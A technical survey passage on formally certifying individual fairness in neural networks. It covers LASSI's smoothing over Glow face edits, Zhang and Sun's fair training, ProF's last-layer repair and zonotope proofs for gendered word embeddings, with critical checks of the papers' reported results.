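The amount of noise is a compromise. With less noise (σ_cs = 0.5), the larger ball must initially contain 98% of the outputs, and the ordinary model's average d_cs for skin tone rises from 33.4 to 42.3. With more noise, the draws reach further beyond the segment. Even at 0.65, about one draw in eight produces a face more extreme than any in the similarity set, so those faces also influence the certified prediction.

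### One radius inside another

Every face in the similarity set has a smoothed representation within d_cs of r_cs, and the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every point less than d_rs from r_cs. So if d_cs < d_rs, all the faces get the same label and the certificate holds. Suppose d_cs is 4 and σ is 2.5. If the leading label provably has 96% of the vote, d_rs is 2.5 · 1.75 ≈ 4.4 and the certificate holds. With 94%, d_rs is about 3.9 and the certificate fails.

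The first radius may be wrong with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.001, so a certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.011. This bound applies to each photograph separately, so about three of 300 certificates could be wrong on average without contradicting the theorem. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed model, which takes up to six seconds to evaluate one image. A company that certified the smoothed model and then used plain R and C to save time would have no certificate for its decisions.

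These radii explain much of the ordinary model's trouble with skin tone. Its average d_cs on 311 validation images was 33.4, and the largest possible d_rs with σ = 10, from a unanimous vote, is 38. For d_rs to reach 33.4, at least 99.96% of the noisy copies must agree, which is unlikely given the scale of the representation. R normalises its 512 outputs to mean zero and variance one, so a typical representation lies about √512 ≈ 23 from the centre of the data, and two unrelated faces lie about 32 apart. If a linear classifier splits the data near the centre, few faces can be 33 away from its boundary.

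Adversarial training greatly reduces d_cs. When Peychev and colleagues tuned LASSI, it still certified 97.1% of the validation images for skin tone at σ = 0.25. The largest possible d_rs at that noise level is 0.95, so d_cs must have been below 0.95 for every certified image.

With a linear classifier and two labels, the consumer would not need a vote. The distance from r_cs to the boundary takes one division to compute, is not capped at 3.81σ and has no sampling error. Smoothing is useful because a consumer may prefer a classifier that has no such formula.

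### Predicting a smile

The main task is to predict whether the person is smiling. The table gives results for the ordinary model and then for LASSI, averaged over five training runs. "Ends agree" is the share of photographs for which the model gives both ends of the range the same label as the original.

| What varies | Certified share | Ends agree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 0.6% → 98.0% | 78.4% → 99.6% | 86.3% → 85.9% |
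| Age | 38.2% → 98.8% | 95.3% → 99.6% | 86.3% → 86.3% |
| Blond hair | 3.4% → 94.7% | 83.3% → 99.2% | 86.3% → 86.4% |
| Heavy makeup | 0.4% → 91.3% | 75.8% → 97.9% | 86.3% → 85.6% |
| Skin tone and age | 0.4% → 97.3% | 78.0% → 99.4% | 86.0% → 85.8% |
| Skin tone, age and blond hair | 0.0% → 86.5% | 77.9% → 96.9% | 86.2% → 85.5% |

For skin tone, the ordinary model changes its answer at one end or the other for 21.6% of people, which is a real failure. It keeps the same answer at both ends for the other 78.4%, but almost none of them get a certificate. LASSI raises the certified share by 97 points but agreement at the ends by only 21, so much of the larger gain comes from making the model easier to certify.

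Adding synthetic faces to the training data without the distance penalty raises the certified share for skin tone to only 12.2%, although the predictions at the two ends then agree for 90.1% of photographs. The certified shares for the two comparison models also vary a lot between training runs. For age, the ordinary model's share is 38.2%, with a standard deviation of 23.4 points, while LASSI's is 98.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

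All the CelebA results come from 312 photographs, every 64th image of the test set, because each image takes six seconds to process. With a sample this small, a certified share of 98% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points either way, and the 0.4-point difference in accuracy for skin tone corresponds to about one photograph. Accuracy also looks better preserved than it would against a stronger comparison, because the ordinary model in the table already uses Glow's codes and the noisy vote. A standard image classifier that works directly on the photographs gets 90.9% on the same images, about five points more than LASSI.

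On a second task, predicting whether someone is wearing earrings, the certified shares are similar to those on the first. For skin tone, they are 24.3% for the ordinary model and 98.5% for LASSI. LASSI is also more accurate on this task, at 85.0% against 81.3%. However, 78.2% of the people in the test photographs wear no earrings, so always answering "no" would be only about three points less accurate than the ordinary model.

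The certified shares depend on how one computes the attribute vector, and some alternatives give the ordinary model much higher ones.

### Larger images, new tasks and a balanced dataset

Glow encodes a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels as 49,152 numbers. For images of this size, Peychev and colleagues added a fifth block to Glow and left the other settings unchanged. Accuracy on the smile task rose to about 90%, but the certified share for skin tone fell to 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points between runs. The certified share stayed at 97.2% for age and was 72.7% for skin tone, age and hair together. The ordinary model got no certificates for skin tone. The settings had been tuned on smaller images, so better tuning might recover part of the loss.

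The producer may not know what the consumer will predict. To test this case, Peychev and colleagues trained R without labels, using only the distance penalty and the reconstruction loss, and then trained classifiers for seven tasks, such as detecting smiles, lipstick and wavy hair. The certified shares ranged from 91.2% to 94.0% when skin tone varied, and from 80.4% to 87.0% when skin tone, age and hair varied together. With skin tone as the only sensitive attribute, accuracy on the smile task was 86.2%, about the same as when the producer knew the task.

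CelebA is unbalanced in many ways; for example, only 4.3% of its training faces are labeled "pale skin". The team therefore also used FairFace, a collection of 97,698 photographs balanced across seven racial groups. The attribute vector runs from the average code of all other faces to the average code of faces labeled "Black", and ε is 0.5, half the usual length. The model predicts the person's age group and was evaluated on 343 photographs.

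| Task | Certified: ordinary | Certified: LASSI | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under or over 30 | 5.7% | 95.0% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| Three age groups | 0.0% | 90.8% | 67.0% | 65.1% |
| Nine age groups | 0.0% | 65.9% | 42.2% | 41.5% |

The share falls as the number of groups rises, because more groups mean more boundaries and a face is then more likely to lie near one. LASSI's classifier is also much less accurate than the best models for all nine groups, which reach about 60% accuracy.

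### Checking certificates against real variations

The value of a proof about Glow's segment depends on how accurately the faces on it show the same person with different skin tones, and CelebA has no such photographs to check them against. Peychev and colleagues therefore turned to 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-drawn objects. The program that draws them can turn an object to any of 15 orientations without changing its colour, size or surroundings. They used orientation in place of the sensitive attribute, and the task was to predict the object's colour.

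The training data was deliberately misleading. Objects in the first five colours appeared only in the first seven orientations, and objects in the other five colours only in the last seven. A model could therefore use orientation to predict colour, and the ordinary model did. It predicted the right colour for 32% of 300 test images, and its prediction changed with orientation for 69.3% of them. LASSI predicted every colour correctly and certified 81.3% of the images. Its predictions varied across the true orientations for 0.3% of them. None of the inconsistent cases was certified at any of the 15 orientations.

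This is encouraging, but 0.3% of 300 images is a single image. The ordinary model's 208 or so inconsistent images would have been a much harder test, but that model received no certificates, so none could be wrong. A turning block is also simpler for Glow to learn than a change in skin tone.

The endpoint comparison gives a second check, this time on faces. Training each of three kinds of model five times on each of ten combinations of task and attributes gave 150 runs. In eight of these runs, one photograph had a certificate even though the model gave a different label at one end of its segment. The certified shares imply roughly 22,000 certificates across all runs, so eight known failures are far fewer than the 1.1% that the theorem allows. But the comparison checks only two points per segment, so it would miss a label that changes in the middle and changes back.

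### Tracing a segment exactly

LASSI uses noise because solvers cannot handle its networks when many inputs vary at once. A segment has only one free number, t, and can be traced exactly through a ReLU network. Each ReLU can bend the line, but the line stays straight between bends. In the toy network from the earlier sections, suppose x₂ stays at 0.5 while x₁ runs from 0 to 8. The score falls in a straight line from 0.7 to 0.4 at x₁ = 3, where the second ReLU switches on, and then in a steeper straight line to −0.6. Checking these two pieces is enough to show that the decision changes only at x₁ = 5.

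*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) bounded how much of the segment between two latent codes keeps a given attribute. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, built a more general tool, GCERT, on the same property. They first retrain a generator so that each direction in its latent space smoothly changes one visible feature. GCERT then passes the segment through the generator and the network under test together. If both are piecewise linear, the result is exact and has no failure probability.

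Yuan and colleagues tested a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. On 100 pairs of CelebA faces, they changed one photograph in each pair and computed bounds on how much of the path from the original to the changed photograph leaves the answer unchanged. The bounds were 95.0% and 98.1% for hair colour, and 60.3% and 69.7% for opening or closing the eyes or adding glasses. They say they expect extending the work to fairness to be straightforward, but they did not certify skin tone, age or sex. Their generator for 256-by-256-pixel photographs produced images too large for the verifiers.

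The same calculation could in principle replace center smoothing in LASSI when a single attribute varies, if R and C are piecewise linear. It would remove the 0.011 failure probability and the need for thousands of noisy copies. With two or three attributes, the set becomes a disc or a ball, and the number of linear pieces can grow much faster.

### Newer image generators

Glow dates from 2018, and other generators now produce more convincing faces, but no later work appears to have extended LASSI's kind of fairness certificate to them. The closest work, *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022), certifies that a face recognition system still identifies the same person when pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses vary. It combines randomized smoothing with directions for these attributes in StyleGAN, a GAN known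 for realistic faces. Because all five attributes can change at once and the certificate concerns identity, it does not isolate the effect of a sensitive attribute such as age or gender.

Other methods do not use named directions. *GSmooth* (2022) extends randomized smoothing to complex image changes that have no convenient formula. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) certifies classifiers of birds and everyday objects by adding noise in every direction of the latent space of two GANs, StyleGAN and BigGAN. It also bounds how many named features of an image, such as those of a bird, can switch on or off without changing the label. This second certificate is closer to what fairness requires, but it treats each feature as either present or absent, with no range in between.

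Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) return to smile prediction on CelebA in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, without using a generator. For each photograph, they find the 500 most similar ones, measure how those differ from one another, and shape the noise to match. The certified set is an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions where real photographs vary more. At their highest noise level, 86% of 100 test photographs were both correctly classified and certified, compared with 45% for noise of equal strength in every pixel. The noise changes skin tone, hair and eyes together, so the result cannot isolate the effect of skin tone. The noise also alters the smile, which should affect a smile classifier's prediction.

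A newer flow model like Glow would fit LASSI more easily than a GAN, because its encoder is exact. *VeriFlow* (2024) presents one designed for verification. Linear conditions on its latent code can describe the set of typical inputs, so a solver can search that set and ignore meaningless noise images. The model has no directions for sensitive attributes, but a regulator could presumably add them as LASSI does.

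Researchers also test fairness with the newest image generators. *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2023) uses a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step, to make four versions of a person in a given occupation, one for each of four perceived races. It discards a set if a separate race classifier places any version outside its intended category, leaving 24,000 images. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses text instructions to edit the apparent sex of faces, producing 720 pairs from CelebA and 632 from another face collection. Human annotators check that the edit worked and that features such as hair colour stayed the same, a stricter check than most of LASSI's faces received. Both studies compare separate images, so neither certifies that a prediction stays the same across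 a range of attribute values.

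## Training or repairing a network so that the guarantee holds

LASSI and LCIFR certify a high share of people mostly because they train the network to make consistent predictions. A verifier must still check each person afterwards, and the check may fail. Two recent methods try to guarantee fairness as part of training or repair. Zhang and Sun start from a network that a verifier has proved fair for every possible person, then train it with updates meant to keep it fair. ProF, developed by Ma and colleagues, takes a finished network that treats similar people differently and computes new weights for it, together with a proof of fairness for a chosen group of people.

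### A fair starting point

Zhang and Sun use the strict definition over the whole input space. A network whose weights are all zero satisfies it, because it gives everyone the same answer. But its neurons all output zero, so training could adjust only the final constant. Zhang and Sun therefore suggest setting each weight and constant randomly to +e⁻¹⁰ or −e⁻¹⁰ (about ±0.000045) and checking the result with Fairify.

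Their main networks have five hidden layers, of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons. Fairify proved the initial network fair on all six datasets, although in its own evaluation it had proved none of the 25 trained networks fair. The last column of the table is the accuracy a classifier would get on the test sets of Ruoss and colleagues by always predicting the more common outcome.

| Dataset | Boxes | Minutes | Accuracy of the initial network | Accuracy of a constant answer |
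|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (Adult) | 16,000 | 38.1 | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Bank marketing | 510 | 4.2 | 71.0% | – |
| German credit | 201 | 2.3 | 75.55% | 71.0% |
| Compas | 14,000 | 12.0 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Health | 6,400 | 14.9 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Law School | 13,394 | 14.5 | 73.7% | 73.7% |

On four datasets, the initial network is exactly as accurate as a constant answer, which is what the suggested recipe should produce. The output neuron multiplies each of its four incoming values, which are already tiny, by ±0.000045 and then adds a constant of ±0.000045, so the constant alone decides the sign of the score. Fairify's proofs are correct but easy, because these initial networks give everyone the same answer. The German credit figure is odd, because accuracy on a single test set of 200 people can only be a multiple of 0.5%.

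### Updates that keep two predictions together

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which is the amount the score would change per unit of that weight. Zhang and Sun give two conditions on the gradients and argue that a fair network stays fair if every weight meets at least one of them:

- The gradients cancel: for any given person, they add up to zero over all values of the sensitive attribute. The pushes on the weight then offset each other, and the weight stays where it is.
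- The gradients agree: they are the same for every value of the sensitive attribute. The weight may then move, but it changes the scores of all versions of the person by the same amount.

The score v · x + w · s, where x is income and s is −1 for a woman and +1 for a man, is fair as long as w is 0. Its gradient with respect to v is x, which is the same for a man and a woman with equal incomes. Its gradient with respect to w is s, so the man's and woman's gradients cancel when added.

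In ordinary training, w would still change. The data contains each person only once, with their actual sex, and the size of each push also depends on how wrong the prediction was. If the men in the data were approved more often than women with the same income, the pushes from men and women would not cancel out, and w would grow.

To prevent this, the method uses randomised response, a technique devised for surveys on sensitive questions. A respondent secretly flips a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or at random, so a single answer reveals little. Here the training algorithm randomises the sensitive attribute each time it uses a record. It keeps the true value with probability

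p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1),

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise picks one of the other values at random. With two values, p is 0.5 for γ = 0, 0.73 for γ = 1 and 0.98 for γ = 4. With 73 values, one for each year of age from 18 to 90, γ = 4 gives only 0.43. The formula needs a finite list, so it doesn't apply directly to a continuous range of ages.

Zhang and Sun propose solving for a γ at which the gradients, weighted by these probabilities, sum to zero. In the income example, a man's record pushes w in its usual direction with probability p and in the opposite direction with probability 1 − p, so on average a fraction 2p − 1 of the push remains. This fraction is 46% at γ = 1 and reaches zero only at γ = 0, where both values are equally likely to be used for training.

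The same holds for any two-valued attribute. If the gradients for men and women are not both zero, and the cancellation must hold for both men's and women's records, then p must be 0.5. The network then trains on a column of noise, which is nearly the same as training without it.

### Fair on average

Under Zhang and Sun's theorem, a network is "expected" to be fair after an update, meaning fair on average over the random draws. That average can be fair even if one draw produces a network that slightly favours men and another produces one that slightly favours women. The theorem is therefore weaker than the claim on their project page that the trained network is certified because "it was never allowed to become unfair".

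In the income example, w is zero on average after an update, but its actual value will be slightly above or below zero. The experiments used 64 records per update and a learning rate of 0.01. If each prediction is off by 0.5, w typically lands about 0.0006 away from zero after one update. Anyone whose income is within that distance of the threshold gets a label that depends on their sex. If income is continuous and the network approves some people and rejects others, such applicants always exist, so a single update would break the global guarantee.

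The paper does bound this randomness, using Chebyshev's inequality. The chance that an update moves a value by more than τ is at most σ² / (δτ²), where σ is the standard deviation for a single record and δ is the number of records sampled. With 64 records, the chance of a move larger than σ/2 is at most 1 in 16. But 100 passes through the census training data take about 40,000 updates. For this bound to keep the combined risk below 1%, each update would need 16 million records, and the dataset has 32,561. Even then, the bound would only show that each move was small, while the guarantee requires no move at all.

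The argument that agreeing gradients preserve fairness is also approximate, because it treats the score as a linear function of the weights. Take the score u + v + u · v · s, where s is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and start with u and v at 0. The gradients for u and v are then 1 for both sexes, yet raising both weights to 0.1 gives a man 0.21 and a woman 0.19. Halving the step cuts the gap to a quarter, but the gap never disappears. To extend the result through the layers, the theorem also assumes that the variance of each neuron's value shrinks to zero, which happens only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

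The argument about updates also depends on similar people having equal scores in the initial network, but Fairify checks only that they have equal labels. The initial network can therefore pass while giving a man and a woman slightly different scores.

A verifier could check the trained networks directly, but Zhang and Sun consider this unnecessary, given their proof. Fairify would be slow, since in an hour it covered only a small fraction of the input space of AC7, a census network. (Zhang and Sun wrongly describe 15 boxes of AC7 as falsified, when Fairify had proved them fair.) FairQuant would have been more practical, at least for finding violations. It took only minutes on AC7, which has as many hidden neurons as the new networks.

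A simple way to make the guarantee exact is to train the network and then set every weight that connects the sensitive column to the first layer to zero. This has the same effect as deleting the column.

### The comparison on six datasets

The evidence for the trained networks is a test by Zhang and Sun on people held out of training. They change each person's sensitive attribute and check whether the predicted label changes. The "tested share" in the table is the percentage of people whose prediction stayed the same under every variation tried. "Global bound" is the MILP training of Benussi and colleagues, and "distributional bound" is the method of Wicker and colleagues.

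| Data and attribute | Ordinary | LCIFR | Global bound | Distributional bound | New method | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 96.8% | 100% | 92.8% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Census, race | 96.6% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Census, sex | 96.4% | 100% | 94.7% | 99.7% | 100% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Bank, age | 84.2% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
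| Credit, age | 88.5% | 100% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Credit, sex | 87.0% | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Compas, race | 90.1% | 100% | 95.7% | 100% | 100% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| Health, sex | 64.1% | 99.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Law School, sex | 25.6% | 51.1% | 98.6% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

The new method reaches 100% on every dataset and loses 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, mostly on Compas. It doesn't do this by giving everyone the same prediction, which would be about 56% accurate on Compas and 74% on Law School. The distributional method may well do that on some datasets, since its accuracy is only 55.4% on Compas and 68.9% on Health. Of 6,512 people in the census data, the new method misclassified 98 whom other methods got right. All 98 earned more than $50,000, but the network predicted a low income for them.

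The Law School row shows the largest gain, but its first two figures are probably certified shares rather than tested ones. Ruoss and colleagues published the same numbers, 25.6% and 51.1%, as certified shares for the same dataset, with race and sex both free to vary. The 64.1% for ordinary training on Health also matches their certified share, and the accuracies match in all three cases. Zhang and Sun conclude that ordinary training treats more than 74% of the Law School test set unfairly, but the tested share can be much higher than the certified share, so these people may only lack a certificate.

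The comparison includes no network trained without the sensitive column. Such a network would score 100% in every row. Without knowing its accuracy, a reader cannot judge whether randomised response has any advantage over deleting the column.

The method adds little to training time. A hundred passes through the census data took 122 seconds, about 2% more than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds. The method also ran on a network with about 8.4 million parameters, which reached 84.9% accuracy, though deleting a column from the data would scale just as well.

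In 2022, Khedr and Shoukry trained networks for global fairness and proved them fair on almost all parts of the Adult input space. Zhang and Sun believe their later method is the first to achieve global individual fairness with formal guarantees, despite this earlier work.

### Repairing the last layer

Retraining isn't always possible, for example when a company has bought a model without its training data. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) proposes correcting a trained network with a post-processing step, guided by counterexamples, which are pairs of similar people whom the network treats differently.

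ProF, which Ma and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in November 2025, changes the network's weights. It needs 100 records to repair and a set of labelled records, at most 500 in the experiments, to preserve accuracy. It treats everything before the last layer as a feature extractor, which turns each person's record into a list of numbers. The last layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds up the results to give the score.

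ProF first adjusts the feature extractor so that similar people have similar features. For each of the 100 people, it uses interval bounds to find a range for every feature over that person's similarity set. The sum of the ranges' widths limits how far apart the features of any two similar people can be. ProF then shrinks the widths relative to their original size over 200 training steps, while a second loss on the labelled records discourages changes that would hurt accuracy. Interval bounds also let this step cover a continuous range of ages.

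The toy network of the earlier sections has two features, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), and its last layer is y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂. With x₁ in [0, 8] and x₂ in [−1, 1], both features range over [0, 14], a total width of 28. If training narrowed each range to [0, 7], the fairness loss would fall by half. Some width usually remains, so this step alone does not guarantee fairness.

To get the guarantee, ProF looks for the smallest change to the last layer's weights and constant that makes each of the 100 people's scores either never negative or always negative over the whole similarity set. The simplest way to cover that set is to let each feature take any value in its range. The worst case for the toy network is then h₁ = h₂ = 14, which no input can produce. To keep everyone's score at 0 or above, both weights have to rise from −0.1 to −1/28 (about −0.036).

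ProF avoids much of this excess by using symbolic bounds, which express the limits on each feature in terms of the inputs:

h₁ ≤ 0.7 · (x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2

h₂ ≤ 0.7 · (x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2

Adding the two lines cancels x₂ and shows that h₁ + h₂ is at most 1.4x₁ + 8.4. Since x₁ is at most 8, the sum can't exceed 19.6, and the weights only have to rise to −1/19.6, or about −0.051. The true maximum of the sum is 16, so an exact method would only have to raise them to −0.0625. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, repairs with symbolic bounds changed the last layer less than repairs with simple ranges and left the networks more accurate.

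### How duality removes the product

The solver has to choose the weights, but the weights multiply features that also vary, and a MILP can't contain such products. ProF removes them with linear programming duality, which proves a bound on the worst case by multiplying the known inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them up. In the toy example, multiplying each symbolic bound by 0.051 and the limit x₁ ≤ 8 by 0.071, then adding the results, cancels both inputs and leaves 0.051 · (h₁ + h₂) ≤ 1. The repaired score, 1 − 0.051 · (h₁ + h₂), is therefore never negative.

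These multipliers are the dual variables. Any permitted choice gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the exact worst case within the symbolic bounds. The features no longer appear in the problem, and it is linear in the weights and multipliers together, so the solver can optimize both at once.

Each of the 100 people also gets a variable Z that is 0 or 1 and decides which label their similarity set receives. If L and U are the lower and upper bounds on the score and M is a very large number, the conditions are

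L ≥ −M · (1 − Z) and U < M · Z.

If Z = 1, L must be at least 0 and U is effectively unconstrained. If Z = 0, U must be below 0 and L is effectively unconstrained. The number of these variables depends on how many people's predictions need repair, not on the size of the network. A complete repair took 18 seconds on average.

A solution always exists, because a last layer with zero weights gives everyone the same answer. To avoid this extreme, ProF looks for the smallest change. But in this step it assigns each similarity set whichever label requires less change, regardless of which is correct. In the toy network, the similarity set is the entire input space, so the repaired network approves everyone.

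### Results beyond the 100 repaired records

The proof covers the similarity sets of the 100 repair records, out of 48,842 in the Adult data. For other inputs, the evidence comes from testing. Ma and colleagues measure the share of inputs with a violation somewhere in their similarity set, first among the repair records, then across the whole dataset, and then among 100,000 random inputs. They compute the first share exactly. For the other two, they test every similar input if the similarity set is finite and a random sample if it isn't.

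The repair removed every violation from the repair records in all nine combinations of dataset and attribute. The table gives the other results before and after repair.

| Dataset | Attribute | Repair records, before | Whole dataset | Random inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | sex | 5% | 1.80% → 0% | 1.76% → 0% | 73.9% → 72.1% |
| Compas | race | 9% | 8.77% → 0% | 2.73% → 0% | 73.9% → 72.5% |
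| Compas | age | 42% | 44.86% → 0.49% | 10.94% → 0.96% | 73.9% → 70.3% |
| Adult | sex | 3% | 2.74% → 0.79% | 0.65% → 0.12% | 85.2% → 82.5% |
| Adult | race | 2% | 4.15% → 1.48% | 0.53% → 0.30% | 85.2% → 82.1% |
| Adult | age | 14% | 21.64% → 0.83% | 3.65% → 0.26% | 85.2% → 83.7% |
| German credit | sex | 3% | 2.60% → 0% | 7.43% → 0% | 72.7% → 69.7% |
| German credit | age | 4% | 2.90% → 0% | 8.77% → 0% | 72.7% → 69.7% |
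| Bank marketing | age | 1% | 1.12% → 0.29% | 6.67% → 1.31% | 89.5% → 89.4% |

On average, the paper reports that ProF reduced violations from 10.56% to 0.43% of the records in whole datasets and from 4.79% to 0.33% of random inputs, while accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points. (The nine original values for whole datasets average 10.06%, which barely affects the result.) The best competing repair method, GRFT, trains directly on pairs of similar people who get different labels. It left violations for 3.02% of the records and 1.31% of the random inputs, and accuracy fell by 3.32 points. GRFT did better than ProF for race on Adult, where it left violations for 0.64% of the records.

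The repair may have made both German credit networks give everyone the same answer, which would make the results less impressive than they look. Both repaired networks are 69.7% accurate, about the same as calling everyone a good risk. Neither has any violations in the dataset or among 100,000 random inputs, which would also be true of a network that gave everyone the same answer.

### Age against sex

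Before the repair, changing age altered the label for 44.86% of the Compas records (about 2,770 of 6,172 people), while changing sex altered it for only 1.80% (about 110). The Adult dataset shows a similar gap, with 21.64% for age and 2.74% for sex.

One reason is that a record counts as unfair if any alternative value changes the label, so an attribute with many values gives the label more chances to change. If each of 45 alternative ages changed the label for a different 1% of records, 45% of records would count as unfair. A test that tried only one of those ages would find very few of the unfair records. The gap also depends on how heavily the network relies on age, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

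On German credit, the figures for age and sex are close, at 2.90% and 2.60%. This is probably because the networks come from the work on Fairify and FairQuant, which had reduced age to two values for this kind of check. If so, the low figure for age is weak evidence of how the network would behave if it received age in years.

Letting several attributes vary at once multiplies the number of possible value combinations. When race and age could both vary, 55.54% of the Compas records had a violation before repair and 3.68% had one after. Across seven such cases, the average share with a violation fell from 26.26% to 1.85% for dataset records and from 8.08% to 0.83% for random inputs. ProF again removed all violations from the repair records, but it didn't always generalise best. For race and age on Compas, 2.56% of random inputs still had a violation after repair with ProF, compared with 1.91%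 with GRFT.

Random sampling can miss rare violations, so Ma and colleagues also ran four testing tools that search for them, mostly by following gradients towards the decision boundary. Averaged over the single attributes and the combinations, the tools found 5% to 16% as many violations in the repaired networks as in the originals. For race on Adult, however, one tool still found 74% as many.

### Small changes in other features

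If only the sensitive attribute varies, the owner of a finished network can enter the same age, say 40, for every applicant instead of repairing the network. The guarantee then covers everyone instead of 100 people. This is simpler than repair because it needs no training data or solver, but it might reduce accuracy more than ProF does, particularly if the network relies heavily on age. The comparison of repair methods doesn't include this option.

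Entering a fixed value for the sensitive attribute isn't enough when other features may also change. Ma and colleagues tested the repair in this setting by letting one ordinary feature vary slightly along with the sensitive attribute: weekly working hours by up to 1 on Adult, the "duration" field by up to 1 on Bank, and the credit amount within an interval of 100 on German credit. The repair again removed all violations from the 100 repair records. Over six combinations, the average share of inputs with a violation fell from 6.68% to 0.52% in the dataset and from 7.69% to 0.59% among random inputs. Across these tests and those with several sensitive attributes, accuracy fell by an average of 2.90 points.

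The effect of letting a second feature change slightly along with age depends on the feature. On Adult, allowing an hour more or less of work raised the share of records with an age violation only from 21.64% to 21.98% before repair. On Bank, allowing a small change in duration raised it from 1.12% to 3.56% of records, and from 6.67% to 23.75% of random inputs. Many of these violations appear only when duration can change, so holding the age field constant would not remove all of them. ProF reduced the violations on Bank to 0.11% of records and 2.75% of random inputs.

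## Gendered words in language models

ProF can let working hours shift by one because hours lie on a scale. The words "male" and "female" have no scale between them, so a verifier has no range to cover. But the first part of a language model, the embedding layer, replaces each word with a fixed list of numbers, which is a point in a continuous space. A proof that covers every point in a small ball around "male" therefore covers every word whose point lies inside that ball.

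In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) build such proofs for small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They turn each record in the Adult census data into a sentence, with phrases such as "sex is female, marital status is Divorced", and train the network to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000.

*Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (Krishna, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier measure based on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with small changes to the numbers representing a gendered word. This measure matched people's judgments of bias better than an existing word-swapping measure did. However, a gradient describes a single point, so it does not prove that the prediction stays the same when another word is substituted.

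### Pulling the words together

In an ordinary embedding, "male" and "female" may lie far apart, and a ball that holds both may also hold many unrelated words. Chen and colleagues therefore train the embedding layer by itself first, on pairs of words, with the loss

(1 − y) · αd + y · max(0, m − d)

Here d is the distance between the two words, and y is 0 for a related pair and 1 for an unrelated one. For gendered words, α is 1,000 and m is 1, so "male" and "female" at distance 0.01 add 10 to the loss, while "boy" and "guitar" at distance 0.4 add 0.6. Training therefore pulls gendered words together much harder than it pushes other words away. A second round of training does the same for ordinary synonyms. Chen and colleagues then freeze the embedding layer and train the rest of the network on the census sentences.

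A comparison network skipped these two steps, and its embedding layer learned only from the census task. "Male" and "female" ended up 0.7581 apart in the coordinate where they differ most, and none of the network's sentences received a certificate. In the frozen layer, the same distance is 0.0003, less than a ten-thousandth of the range of the layer's coordinates (−1.70 to 1.74).

The pre-training therefore removes much of the difference that the proof examines. If both words had identical numbers, swapping them could not change the prediction, as if the sex column had been deleted. The verifier only has to show that the later layers do not amplify a gap of 0.0003 into a different prediction.

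### Zonotopes and the search for a radius

To enclose all possible outputs, Chen and colleagues use zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … with every β between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and each g is a direction. Unlike separate intervals, two quantities in a zonotope can share the same β, so their variation can cancel. Weighted sums keep this form exactly. For a curved or bent function, the verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds a new β for the gap between them.

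In the toy network of the earlier sections, y = 1 − 0.1 · ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 · ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), let x₁ range over [0, 3] and x₂ over [−1, 1]. The zonotope writes them as x₁ = 1.5 + 1.5β₁ and x₂ = β₂. Each ReLU's input z runs from −6 to 9, and its output lies between 0.6z and 0.6z + 3.6, or 0.6z + 1.8 + 1.8β with a new β. Adding the two outputs cancels β₂ and leaves

y = 0.46 − 0.18β₁ − 0.18β₃ − 0.18β₄

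The zonotope's lowest value is −0.08, and the true minimum is 0.1. This bound is much tighter than the −0.8 that interval propagation gave for the same inputs, but it still fails to certify the set.

The proof may succeed on a smaller set. If x₁ ranges from 0 to t, the zonotope certifies the decision up to t ≈ 2.52, although the decision actually stays the same up to t = 4. Chen and colleagues run the same kind of search on sentences, letting every coordinate of every word move by up to ε and using binary search to find the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. They certify a sentence if this ε is at least as large as the distance between the gendered words.

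### Which words the radius covers

The network with eight transformer blocks was certified for 45 of 50 sentences (90%). Its threshold of 0.0003 is the largest distance from "male" or "female" to any of that word's 50 nearest neighbours. The neighbours include "mother", "queen" and "himself", but also "deer" and "lion".

Census sentences contain other gendered words. A married man's record contains "relationship is Husband", so changing the sex consistently also requires changing "husband" to "wife", and those two words are 0.0006 apart. Chen and colleagues publish the radius for each sentence, so readers can recount the certificates for other word pairs.

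| Word pair | Distance | Sentences with a large enough radius |
|---|---|---|
| male, female | 0.0003 | 45 of 50 |
| man, woman | 0.0004 | 43 |
| boy, girl | 0.0005 | 41 |
| husband, wife | 0.0006 | 39 |
| monk, nun | 0.0007 | 30 |
| big, large | 0.0027 | 0 |
| wizard, witch | 0.0538 | 0 |

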